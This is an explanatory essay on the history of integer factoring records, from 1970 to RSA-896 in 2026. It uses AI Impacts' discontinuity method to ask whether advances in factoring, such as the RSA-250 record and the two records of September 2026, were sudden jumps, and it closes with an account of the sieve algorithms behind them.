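# Whether progress in integer factoring and other algorithmic problems is smooth or sudden, and how much warning large gains give

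## Integer factoring and the ways its progress is measured

Integer factoring is the problem of finding whole numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is a given whole number. For example, 15 is 3 × 5 and 105 is 3 × 5 × 7, while 7 has no such factors and is therefore prime. Since the late 1970s, people have kept dated records of how large a number they can factor, and often of the resources this took. Forecasters use those records as evidence on whether algorithms improve steadily or in sudden large gains, and on how much warning comes before a large gain. One example is *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a 2017 page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop.

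### Why multiplying is easy and factoring is hard

Carl Pomerance, a number theorist who invented one of the main factoring algorithms, recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that a school mathematics contest around 1960 gave him five minutes to factor 8051, and that he ran out of time. The straightforward method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime until one leaves no remainder. For 8051 this takes 23 divisions, the last by 83, and gives 83 × 97. Computing 8051 from 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

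The difference in work between multiplying and factoring becomes enormous for longer numbers. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes 2,500 products of single digits, which a computer finishes at once. *Integer Factoring* (Lenstra, 2000), a survey by a mathematician who worked on many of the record factorings, gives the number of steps needed to factor the product by trial division as about its square root in the worst case. For a 100-digit number, the square root is around 10⁵⁰. At a billion divisions a second, a machine would need about 3 × 10³³ years. Trying only primes helps little, since about one number in 115 below 10⁵⁰ is prime, and nobody could store a list of them all.

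Two related tasks are easy for numbers of any practical length. The first is proving that a number has factors, which quick tests can do without finding any of them. The second is checking a proposed factorization. When a team factored a 232-digit number in 2009, the search took the equivalent of 2,000 years on one processor core. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* printed the two factors, and any reader with a computer could multiply them to confirm the result. Factoring records are therefore unusually trustworthy as data, although a team could still understate how much computation it used.

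Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. According to Lenstra, the only evidence that it is hard is that people have so far failed to find a fast and practical method. (He leaves aside quantum algorithms, which he did not consider practical.) So no theorem rules out a very large gain, and any confidence that one is unlikely has to come from the historical record.

### General-purpose algorithms

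Some numbers are much easier to factor than others of the same length. The contest problem, 8051, can be factored quickly by writing it as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This method is quick only because the factors, 83 and 97, are so close together. Trial division is also quick for many numbers, since 88% of positive integers have a prime factor below 100.

Mathematicians distinguish two kinds of factoring algorithm. The running time of a special-purpose algorithm depends on some feature of the number or its unknown factors, such as one factor being small. The running time of a general-purpose algorithm depends only on the size of the number. *Factorization of RSA-140 Using the Number Field Sieve* (Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues, 1999) reports that, after factoring a hard 140-digit number, the team completely factored 10²¹¹ − 1 using a variant suited to numbers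 of that special form. The second number is 71 digits longer but took only slightly more computing. Plotting both results on one chart would therefore wrongly suggest a sudden gain in factoring ability.

### RSA encryption and the RSA numbers

For most of the twentieth century, few mathematicians cared how fast they could factor. Pomerance recalls that most books largely ignored the task because it was possible in principle. Interest grew after 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the RSA encryption system. Their paper *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* says the novelty is that a user can publish the key that encrypts messages without revealing the key that decrypts them.

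A small example with 8051, which is 83 × 97, shows how factoring breaks RSA. The user publishes 8051 and an exponent, say 5. To send the message 10, a correspondent computes 10⁵ = 100,000, divides by 8051 and sends the remainder, 3388. The user raises 3388 to a private exponent, 3149, and divides by 8051 again, which leaves a remainder of 10. To find the private exponent, the user first computes (83 − 1) × (97 − 1) = 7872, then finds the number that, multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7872. An eavesdropper who can factor 8051 can calculate the same exponent and read all messages sent to the user. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021) count the step that produced 7872 among the tasks that are hard without the two primes.

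People who rely on RSA have to pick a key length that will still be safe years later, so they need to forecast progress in factoring as well as know its present state. According to Cavallar and colleagues, after 1977 people began to keep track of the largest difficult numbers factored, and teams presented each new record at cryptography conferences.

Sizes are given in decimal digits or bits (binary digits). One decimal digit is worth about 3.32 bits, so a 240-digit number has about 795 bits. Adding a digit makes a number about ten times larger, and adding a bit about doubles it.

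On 18 March 1991 the company RSA Data Security opened the RSA Factoring Challenge, a contest with cash prizes. One of its purposes was to "track" the state of the art, according to the announcement, *RSA factoring challenge* (Kaliski, 1991). The company published a list of numbers, from 100 to 500 digits long, that it believed were the hardest to factor. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *RSA factoring challenge* (Kaliski, 2005), says there were originally 41 of these RSA numbers, each the product of two primes of about equal length. The equal lengths rule out a small factor that a special-purpose algorithm might find by luck.

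Two of the rules shaped the data that forecasters now use. Each quarter, the largest prize went to whoever factored the smallest of the numbers newly solved that quarter, which kept attention on the boundary between what people could and could not factor. The company also invited entrants to state the date, their method and their computing time in MIP-years. A MIP-year is the work that a machine running a million instructions per second does in a year.

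The company relaunched the contest in 2001, with prizes ranging from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2048-bit number (Trei 2001, *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges*). AI Impacts counts 54 RSA numbers in all. The suffix in each name counts decimal digits in the original list and bits in the 2001 list, so RSA-768, which has 768 bits or 232 digits, is smaller than RSA-240. The contest ended in 2007, when the company said that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms well enough to do without it. Teams have continued to factor the numbers without prizes.

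### How running time grows with size

A record gives one point: this number, on this date. To compare algorithms, mathematicians ask how the running time grows as numbers get longer, and for factoring they usually answer in L-notation:

L[a, c] = exp( c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a) )

N is the number to factor, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse, the exponential function. ln N is about 2.3 times the number of decimal digits in N, so it serves as a measure of N's length. The constant c matters, but a, which ranges from 0 to 1, matters more.

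At a = 0 the formula reduces to (ln N)^c, a fixed power of the length, which is polynomial time. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by a fixed amount, such as eight if c is 3. At a = 1 the formula reduces to N^c, which is exponential in the length, so each extra digit multiplies the work by the same factor. Trial division is exponential, with c = 1/2, because it may have to test divisors up to the square root of N. Values of a between 0 and 1 give subexponential time, which is slower than any polynomial in the long run and faster than any exponential. The quadratic sieve, the leading general-purpose algorithm of the 1980s, has a = 1/2, and its successor, the number field sieve, has a = 1/3.

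Setting c = 1 throughout and doubling the length from about 100 digits to about 200 shows how much depends on a:

| a | L for about 100 digits | L for about 200 digits | Growth in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 461 | 2 times |
| 1/3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | about 1,000 times |
| 1/2 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ | about 50 million times |
| 1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ times |

The table's entries are rates of growth, not counts of computer operations. The full formulas include an extra term, written o(1), that approaches zero as N tends to infinity but is not zero for any number that people actually factor. Lenstra warns against dropping this term and presenting the result as the number of cycles a factoring needs. He accepts using the result to extrapolate from the known time for one number to the time for another of similar length.

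### Three measures of progress

The simplest measure is the size of the largest number that anyone has factored with a general-purpose algorithm. AI Impacts dates a digit record to the first factoring of any number with at least that many digits. The measure needs no estimates, but it can rise even when algorithms don't improve, because a team willing to pay for more machines can always factor a somewhat larger number by the old method. It also depends on which targets are available. The original RSA list goes up in intervals of ten digits, so a team able to factor 147 digits and hoping for a prize would have attacked the 140-digit number. The record also includes only the factorings that people make public. AI Impacts thinks earlier secret factorings are unlikely because such work is expensive and would probably become known. That argument is more convincing for university teams than for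 an intelligence agency trying to break a key.

The second measure is how much computing it takes to factor a number of some fixed size. Researchers stated this in MIP-years in the 1990s and now tend to use core-years (one processor core running for a year) or GPU-years (one graphics processor running for a year). These units cannot be converted exactly into one another. The computing required can fall for years without a new size record because nobody attempts a larger number. A size can also still require a lot of computing long after it first appears in the record. AI Impacts notes that teams had factored 116-digit numbers by 1991, yet factoring a particular 116-digit number from a "most wanted" list still counted as an achievement in 1996. Measured progress also depends on whether one counts money or operations, since cheaper chips make a computation less expensive without reducing the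 number of steps.

The third measure is how fast running time grows with the size of the number, which L-notation expresses. Estimates of this growth are either heuristic or proven. A heuristic estimate rests on an assumption that fits experience but that nobody has proved. The main algorithms generate many auxiliary numbers while searching for ones with only small prime factors, and the usual assumption is that these numbers behave as if they were random. Pomerance writes of one such estimate, "This is not a theorem; it is a conjecture." A proven bound needs no such assumption, and a mathematician can improve one without making any actual factoring faster. A better growth rate may also leave the size record unchanged, because it describes running time for very long numbers. The new algorithm is slower than the old one below some crossover size, which may be too large for anyone to factor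 in practice.

The factoring of a 140-digit number in 1999 was an advance in computing time but not in the formula for how that time grows with the size of the number. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, L[1/3, 1.923], going from the previous record of 130 digits to 140 should have multiplied the computing time by nearly four. Cavallar and colleagues estimate that it only doubled, a twofold gain in three years. They credit mainly a better way of choosing the algorithm's starting polynomials, along with faster memory in their machines.

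### Why forecasters study factoring

AI Impacts chose factoring as an algorithmic problem whose progress is well documented and should inform expectations about algorithmic problems in general, including those in AI. The group also had the impression that people had been trying fairly consistently to factor longer numbers, so the size record tracks a goal they were pursuing rather than a by-product of other work. If effort had come in bursts, a sudden rise in the record might show only that more people were trying. The steady effort is only an impression, though, and AI Impacts suggests checking how far the prizes drove progress.

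The page lists questions that the factoring record should help answer, including how smooth progress tends to be (how closely it keeps to its earlier trend) and how much warning there is of rapid progress. AI Impacts also asks whether events that experts call conceptual insights show up in measured performance. This is not obvious, since an idea can be admired for years before it improves performance.

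AI Impacts also wants to know how much of any improvement comes from better hardware and how much from better algorithms, and whether the two reinforce each other. If a new algorithm makes it feasible to factor a large number for the first time, people may put more machines on the problem, and the record would then rise by more than the algorithm alone would have raised it.

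## What counts as a jump, tested on the largest numbers factored

AI Impacts has a test for jumps that works on any dated series of records. By this test, one factoring record since 1988 came at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, when that trend is measured over about ten years or more. It was the 250-digit record of February 2020, and it qualifies only against the trend from 2009 to 2019, when the largest number factored barely grew. Against the trend since 1988, it came about two years early.

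### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts calls a jump a "discontinuity". Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines this as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating past progress. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement, which lets it compare advances in subjects as different as bridges and explosives.

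AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation as the group did it in December 2019. A researcher first finds the earlier rate of progress, by taking two data points from before the advance and dividing the difference between them by the years between them. The researcher then divides the new advance by that rate and subtracts the years that passed since the last data point:

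jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. A negative result means the advance came later than it would have at the earlier rate.

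Because of this subtraction, AI Impacts does not count a discontinuity if nothing happens for a hundred years and then a hundred years' worth of progress arrives at once, since the measure has only caught up with its trend.

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate, and AI Impacts has no formula for choosing the period over which to measure it. Its researchers choose the period by judgement and reconsider their choice at each new data point. They normally assume either a straight line or an exponential curve, and treat a series that does not bend upwards as a straight line. If progress speeds up, they keep the old rate after one surprising advance and start a new trend only after two in a row. They don't test a point if it has fewer than two earlier points or if they suspect that earlier data are missing.

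AI Impacts reports a jump if it is worth at least ten years of progress, and calls it large if it is worth at least a hundred. The ten-year threshold is a convention, and elsewhere AI Impacts describes an advance in computer chess worth a bit over five years as a discontinuity. Researchers also judge whether a jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. When data are sparse or noisy, a new point can be ten years ahead of the best-guess trend line without being very surprising.

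AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in other technologies. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are probably higher than for technology in general. Even in this sample, 18 trends had no jump of ten years or more, so it would not be strange for factoring to have none either.

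### Large steps, fast progress and changes of rate

A step is the difference between one record and the next, however long the wait between them. A large step after a long wait may not be a jump. Progress can also be very fast and still smooth. If a quantity has doubled every year for twenty years, another doubling in the next year just continues the trend.

A change of rate is harder to separate from a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before the first jet-propelled vehicles, and by 164 miles an hour each year afterwards. No record was ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records. When AI Impacts split the history into several straight lines, it found four jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Katja Grace, who wrote up the group's results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), writes that the developments came so close together that none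 was very far from average progress. She thinks the changes of rate are the more basic fact here.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conducting electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of earlier progress. At about the same time, the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. If it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

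### The record from 1970 to 2026

The table lists the largest numbers factored with general-purpose algorithms. The entries for 1970 and 1980 are Pomerance's rough estimates of what people could factor at the time. The first specific record in AI Impacts' data is from 1988. The exact dates from 2003 to 2020 come from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at LORIA, a French computer science laboratory.

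| Date | Digits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 20 | estimate |
| 1980 | about 50 | estimate |
| 1988 | 106 | |
| January 1991 | 116 | |
| 1993 | 120 | RSA-120 |
| April 1994 | 129 | RSA-129 |
| 1996 | 130 | RSA-130 |
| February 1999 | 140 | RSA-140 |
| August 1999 | 155 | RSA-155 |
| 3 December 2003 | 174 | RSA-576 |
| 2 May 2005 | 176 | part of 11²⁸¹ + 1 |
| 9 May 2005 | 200 | RSA-200 |
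| 12 December 2009 | 232 | RSA-768 |
| 2 December 2019 | 240 | RSA-240 |
| 28 February 2020 | 250 | RSA-250 |
| 3 September 2026 | 260 | RSA-260 |
| 19 September 2026 | 270 | RSA-896 |

The table leaves out a few smaller steps before December 2003. The date for RSA-260 comes from PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry on the larger of its two factors. The entry credits Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition. In *RSA-896* (2026), Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says he factored that number on 19 September and lists both factors. At the end of November 2026, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita still gave 896 bits, the size of Weis's number, as the largest publicly verifiable result.

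In 2017, when the record was 232 digits, AI Impacts described progress between 1988 and 2009 as relatively smooth. It knew of thirteen new records after the one in 1988, or one every 1.6 years on average. Half of them came in the same year as the previous record or the year after, and the longest gap was four years. The record rose by about 6 digits a year over those two decades, and by about 4.5 digits a year since 1970.

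The second figure shows how much the rate depends on the period chosen. The record rose from 20 to 232 digits between 1970 and 2017, a gain of 212 digits in 47 years, or 4.5 digits a year. The last seven of those years had no new record, and ending the period at the 2009 record gives 5.4 digits a year.

The rate has changed a great deal since 2009:

| Period | Gain in digits | Digits a year |
|---|---|---|
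| 1970 to 1980 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1980 to 1988 | 56 | 7.0 |
| 1988 to December 2009 | 126 | 5.9 |
| December 2009 to December 2019 | 8 | 0.8 |
| December 2009 to February 2020 | 18 | 1.8 |
| December 2009 to 19 September 2026 | 38 | 2.3 |

The slowdown after 2009 is larger than any single advance in the record. If the record had kept rising as it did from 1988 to 2009, it would have passed 270 digits in mid-2016, ten years before anyone factored a number that long. It would have reached about 290 digits by December 2019 and 330 by September 2026.

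The first two rows of the table also show an apparent jump, but the evidence for it is weak. The record grew by 56 digits between 1980 and 1988, which would have taken almost 19 years at three digits a year. That puts the 1988 record more than ten years ahead of the 1970s trend. But that trend comes from two rough estimates, and the table is missing records between 50 and 106 digits that must have been set in the 1980s. Including them would probably split the gain into several smaller ones. AI Impacts would leave the 1988 record untested under its own rules.

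### The large steps of 2005 and 2009

The two largest steps in AI Impacts' data reached 200 digits in 2005 and 232 digits in 2009. The group estimated that each equaled around five years of earlier progress or slightly more. These estimates don't subtract the years each step took, so on their own they don't show whether either record was a jump.

The next table applies the full calculation to these two records and the four since. It gives two versions where the choice of trend makes a large difference. The 1988 record has no exact date, so the calculations use mid-1988. Moving that date by six months changes the results by less than 0.2 years.

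| Record | Step in digits | Years since last record | Period of earlier trend | Digits a year on that trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200, May 2005 | 24 | 0.02 | 1988 to 2005 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| RSA-768, December 2009 | 32 | 4.6 | 1988 to 2005 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| RSA-240, December 2019 | 8 | 10.0 | 1988 to 2009 | 5.9 | −8.6 |
| RSA-250, February 2020 | 10 | 0.24 | 2009 to 2019 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
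| RSA-250, February 2020 | 10 | 0.24 | 1988 to 2019 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| RSA-260, September 2026 | 10 | 6.5 | 2009 to 2020 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| RSA-260, September 2026 | 10 | 6.5 | 1988 to 2020 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| RSA-896, September 2026 | 10 | 0.04 | 2009 to 2026 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| RSA-896, September 2026 | 10 | 0.04 | 1988 to 2026 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The 2009 step to RSA-768 was the largest, at 32 digits, but it was hardly a jump. At the earlier rate of 5.6 digits a year, a gain of that size would have taken 5.7 years. The previous record was 4.6 years old, so RSA-768 came only about one year early. At AI Impacts' rounded rate of 6 digits a year, it came 0.7 years early.

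The 2005 step was smaller but further ahead of its trend. One team factored a 176-digit number on 2 May, and a week later another factored RSA-200, which is 24 digits longer. At the trend rate, that gain would have taken 5.8 years.

Part of that result is because the 176-digit record was late, adding only two digits in 17 months. Without it, the previous record would be the 174 digits of December 2003, and RSA-200 would be 4.5 years ahead. So a modest record by one team made the next team's record look more sudden without affecting what the second team could do.

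RSA-200 also raised the trend used to judge later records. The record's average growth since 1988 was 4.2 digits a year on 2 May 2005 and 5.6 a week later. Measured against the lower rate, RSA-768 would have been about three years early instead of one.

### The 2020 record and the choice of trend

In December 2019, Boudot, Gaudry and four colleagues factored RSA-240, only eight digits longer than the ten-year-old record. Less than three months later, they factored RSA-250.

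In the decade before RSA-250, the record grew by an average of 0.8 digits a year. At that rate, a ten-digit gain would have taken 12.5 years. It took three months, so RSA-250 was 12.2 years early, which is above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At the average rate since 1988, the same gain would have taken 2.3 years, making RSA-250 only 2.1 years early.

If the pace from 1988 to 2009 had continued, the record would have reached about 292 digits in February 2020. RSA-250 was 42 digits short of that, or about seven years late. The other two calculations don't make this comparison, and RSA-250 looks early in them because AI Impacts' calculation starts again from the most recent record. RSA-240 was a low starting point, so any quick advance from it would look early, even if the record stayed below the earlier trend.

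RSA-250 looks like a jump only because the team also factored RSA-240 and announced it first, and the 176-digit number had the same effect in 2005. If the team had published only RSA-250, the record would have gone from 232 to 250 digits in 10.2 years. At the rate from 1988 to 2009, a gain of 18 digits took about three years, so RSA-250 would have been seven years late.

One reason to prefer the longer trend is that the slow trend has only two points, 232 digits in 2009 and 240 in 2019. AI Impacts allows that a run of slow years may be noise in a flatter trend, in which case they would be averaged with earlier progress. Two points also don't establish a trend that a later record could clearly break, so even the 12-year result would be hard to call robust.

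The second reason is that measuring the trend over a short period can make ordinary progress look like a very large jump. Between April 1994 and 1996, the record rose only from 129 to 130 digits. At that rate of half a digit a year, the 140-digit record of 1999 would be about 17 years ahead of trend. Few people would call that a jump, since the record had risen by 13 digits between January 1991 and April 1994. The ten slow years after 2009 are better evidence of a real slowdown than the two slow years after 1994, but the single new record at the end of them is still weak evidence for a trend.

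### The two records of September 2026

RSA-260 was not a jump on either trend. It added ten digits in 6.5 years. At the 2009 to 2020 rate of 1.8 digits a year, that gain would have taken 5.7 years, so the record came about ten months late. On the trend since 1988, it came more than four years late. The size of the number was close to what the recent trend predicted for that year, although news reports presented the record as a sudden event and it came with little public notice.

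RSA-896 followed 16 days later and also added ten digits. At the rate since 2009, ten digits take 6.0 years, so it was 5.9 years ahead. On the trend since 1988, it was 2.4 years ahead. Both figures are below ten years, though the first is as large as the advance of May 2005.

The ten-digit spacing of the RSA numbers accounts for much of the six years. A team setting a record with one of them must add ten digits, which is about six years of progress at 1.7 digits a year, so any second record in quick succession would have produced the same figure. Teams could take smaller steps by factoring other hard numbers, as in May 2005, but every record since then has been an RSA number.

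Treating the two records as one removes the effect of their order. The record went from 250 to 270 digits in just under 6.6 years. At the rate from 2009 to 2020, twenty digits would take 11.3 years, so the pair came almost five years early. At the rate since 1988, they would take 4.4 years, so it came about two years late. In 2020, leaving out the smaller record turned a 12-year jump into a seven-year delay on the longer trend. The 2026 advance depends less on the smaller record, since it remains ahead of the recent trend without RSA-260, though not ahead of the longer one.

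It is not yet clear whether faster progress began in September 2026. Ten digits in 16 days is equivalent to more than 200 digits a year, a rate that should not be extrapolated. Under AI Impacts' rule, a researcher would adopt a faster rate only after two surprising advances in a row. RSA-260 was slightly late on the recent trend, so only RSA-896 has come early so far. The next record will be better evidence of the rate than the gap between these two.

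### Digits, difficulty and the shape of the trend

So far the step and the earlier rate have been measured in decimal digits. Measuring them in bits would multiply both by the same factor, so the number of years would stay the same apart from rounding. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives the length of RSA-260 as 862 bits, so RSA-896 is 34 bits longer.

RSA-896 is about 19 billion times larger than RSA-260, so it would be more than a hundred billion years ahead of a straight-line trend in the size of the numbers from RSA-250 to RSA-260. A straight line is a bad choice of trend, since record sizes have always grown by multiplication. Counting digits avoids the problem, because adding a constant number of digits a year means that the numbers grow exponentially.

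How large a jump appears can depend on the shape of the trend it is measured against, even when the alternatives are all reasonable. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

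The main alternative to measuring factoring records in digits is to measure them by the work they require. Adding a digit to a 230-digit number multiplies the work by less than adding a digit to a 110-digit number. The formula for the number field sieve's running time gives a rough estimate of the work for each record, though it is imprecise over so wide a range and the earliest records used other algorithms. We can still use it to check whether the conclusions change when equal steps mean equal multiplications of work instead of equal numbers of digits.

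By this measure, the difficulty of the record roughly doubled each year from 1988 to 2009 and has grown by about 25% a year since. This slowdown is a little sharper than the one measured in digits. RSA-768 was about one year early in digits but is almost exactly on time by this measure, because its 32-digit gain came at sizes where each digit adds relatively less work. Changing the unit alters the results for records since 2019 by less than half a year, because these numbers are so close in length that ten more digits multiply the work by between 2.6 and 2.7.

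The unit matters much more for very large advances. In late November 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita, people on social media were repeating a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, but no company had offered public proof. RSA-2048 has 617 digits, so factoring it soon after RSA-896 would add 347 digits to the record. That equals about 150 years of progress at the rate since 2009, or about 80 years at the rate since 1988. Measured by difficulty, the same advance equals about 110 years at the rate since 2009, or 48 years at the rate since 1988. All four figures are far above ten years, so the advance would clearly be a jump. It would pass AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large jump at the rate since 2009, but not at the rate since 1988.

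### Records appear when someone pays for them

As AI Impacts points out, a record shows what someone was willing to pay for, since more hardware could always have produced a larger one. All of these calculations instead treat a record as a measure of what people could factor on that date.

Grace discusses a similar problem with the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile, so this was a jump of 227 years. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and was meant to damage morale. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, which would mean that the jump came mostly from a change in demand.

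Low demand may also explain part of the six-year wait before RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the six people who factored RSA-250, is quoted in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* as calling Lu's result "certainly feasible". He said that RSA-260 should need roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250. On that estimate, a sponsor willing to pay for three times the computing used for RSA-250 in 2020 could have had the record years earlier. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that Lu put the equivalent cost of his own computation at about $414,000. A large AI company can afford that far more easily than a university project with no prize to win.

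The 16 days between the two records are even less informative about the state of the art. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle graphics processors. The interval depended on when two people at different companies had machines available and decided to use them for factoring. If Weis had gone first, RSA-260 would never have been a record, and the record would have risen by 20 digits in a single step.

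AI Impacts' data from before 2017 give a rough idea of how far willingness to pay can move the date a number is factored. They include at least eight numbers that were not records but that people still seem to have found difficult. Teams factored many of these five to seven years after the first number of the same length. So a record could be several years ahead of what other teams thought worth doing, and one unusually generous sponsor could bring a date forward by about as much as the advances of May 2005 and September 2026.

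A departure of five or six years from the trend in digits factored is weak evidence that factoring methods suddenly improved, because higher spending could also explain it. A departure of several decades would be much harder to explain that way.

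## New factoring algorithms and when their gains appeared

The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, is the biggest advance in general-purpose factoring since the 1970s, judged by how running time grows with the size of the number. Its first size record came in April 1996 and was one digit longer than the previous record. The method saved a modest amount of work at that size, and it saves far more at 250 digits, which nobody reached until 2020.

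### Making two squares out of many small factorizations

All the leading general-purpose factoring algorithms since 1970 look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, the number to be factored. Writing N itself as a difference of two squares factors it at once, as in 8051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97, but few numbers lie so close to a square. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik relaxed the requirement to any multiple of N, though *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method* credits Seelhoff with using the same idea in 1886.

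In symbols, the goal is x² ≡ y² modulo N, which means that x² and y² leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides x − y or x + y, some of its primes divide x − y and the rest divide x + y. The greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then a factor of N other than 1 and N, and a computer can find it about as fast as it can multiply. If N is odd and has at least two different prime factors, at least half of the possible pairs x and y work.

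Pomerance shows how Kraitchik might have factored 2041. The first square above 2041 is 46², so he starts there and subtracts 2041 from each square in turn:

| x | x² − 2041 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 |
| 48 | 263 | 263 |
| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 |
| 50 | 459 | 3³ × 17 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 |

None of these differences is a square, but the product of 75, 168, 360 and 560 is 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ × 5⁴ × 7². Every exponent is even, so the product is a square, 50,400². Each difference leaves the same remainder as its x² when divided by 2041, so (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² and 50,400² also leave the same remainder. The two numbers being squared leave remainders of 311 and 1416. These differ by 1105, which shares the factor 13 with 2041, so 2041 = 13 × 157.

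John Brillhart and Michael Morrison found a systematic way to choose the right combination, which nobody can spot by eye when N is large. They fixed a list of small primes, kept only the auxiliary numbers that factor completely over that list, and recorded which exponents were odd in each factorization. Once there are more such numbers than primes on the list, it follows from linear algebra that some combination must have only even exponents. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, five numbers are always enough, though four were enough in the example.

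The slow part is finding auxiliary numbers with only small prime factors, because they become very rare as numbers get longer. By Lenstra's count, 40% of the numbers up to 72 have no prime factor above 5, compared with 0.05% of the numbers up to a million. As a rough rule, a D-digit number has only prime factors of at most k digits with probability u^(−u), where u is D/k. By this rule, about one 100-digit number in 2 × 10²⁰ has only prime factors below a million, compared with about one 50-digit number in 50 million. Thomé (2022) warns in *CSE291-14*, a set of lecture slides on the number field sieve, that the rule is quite inaccurate, but it still explains why so many improvements in factoring work by testing shorter numbers.

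### Continued fractions

In 1931 D. H. Lehmer and R. E. Powers proposed taking the auxiliary numbers from the continued fraction of √N, which produces increasingly accurate fractional approximations to √N. Squaring the numerators of these fractions and reducing modulo N gives numbers no larger than 2√N, with about half as many digits as N. Kraitchik's differences start at a similar size but grow as x moves away from √N.

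The method became practical only when Morrison and Brillhart added their linear algebra. In 1970 they used it to factor 2¹²⁸ + 1, which has 39 digits. Pomerance estimates that hard 20-digit numbers were barely possible to factor that year, and *Factoring method chronology* describes hard 27-digit numbers as intractable in 1967. This is the best candidate in factoring for a new algorithm that abruptly raised the record. However, nobody has a dated series from the 1960s to compare it with, and the mathematical idea was already 39 years old.

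### The quadratic sieve

Early in 1981, Pomerance thought of a faster way to find the useful numbers among Kraitchik's differences. A continued-fraction program had to test each auxiliary number separately. Kraitchik's differences are values of the polynomial x² − N, so the ones divisible by a given prime recur at regular intervals. In the example, 7 divides 168, the value at x = 47, so it also divides 875, the value at x = 54, and the value at every seventh x after that. A program can therefore take one prime at a time and mark every value that prime divides, without dividing. Values with enough marks have only small prime factors.

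In February 1984 a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States used the quadratic sieve to factor 2²⁵¹ − 1 in 32 hours on a Cray supercomputer. The chronology lists the number Sandia factored, which came from Mersenne's list, as having 69 digits. This was apparently the part of 2²⁵¹ − 1 that remained after small factors were divided out. Judged by the rough trend of the 1970s, the 69-digit record came two or three years early.

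The formulas suggest a larger gain than that. Pomerance's heuristic estimate of the total time is L[1/2, 1.414] if a program tests every auxiliary number by trial division, and L[1/2, 1] if it uses sieving. With lower-order terms dropped, the work needed to factor a 50-digit number at the first rate is enough to factor an 89-digit number at the second. The record took several years to rise that much, with help from faster machines. This is partly because the older method, continued fractions, was better than the simple estimate implies. Bernstein (2006) reports in *Integer factorization* that Pomerance's own comparison at the time showed a much smaller gap between the two methods. Bernstein thinks that with modern subroutines continued fractions would be only slightly slower than the quadratic sieve, and he calls the reasons for the switch "quaint in retrospect".

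The date of the idea behind the quadratic sieve is arguable, because Richard Schroeppel proposed a related algorithm, the linear sieve, in 1977. It already used polynomial values so that a program could sieve them. The quadratic sieve is a special case of the linear sieve with less bookkeeping.

The next improvement limited the growth of the values of x² − N. By the mid-1980s Peter Montgomery, extending an idea of J. A. Davis and D. B. Holdridge, had replaced the single polynomial with a large family of them. A program could use each polynomial for a short range of x, then switch to another before the values grew large. Separate computers could also work on separate polynomials with almost no communication. Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse used this in 1988 to factor a 100-digit number on volunteers' computers, which returned results by email.

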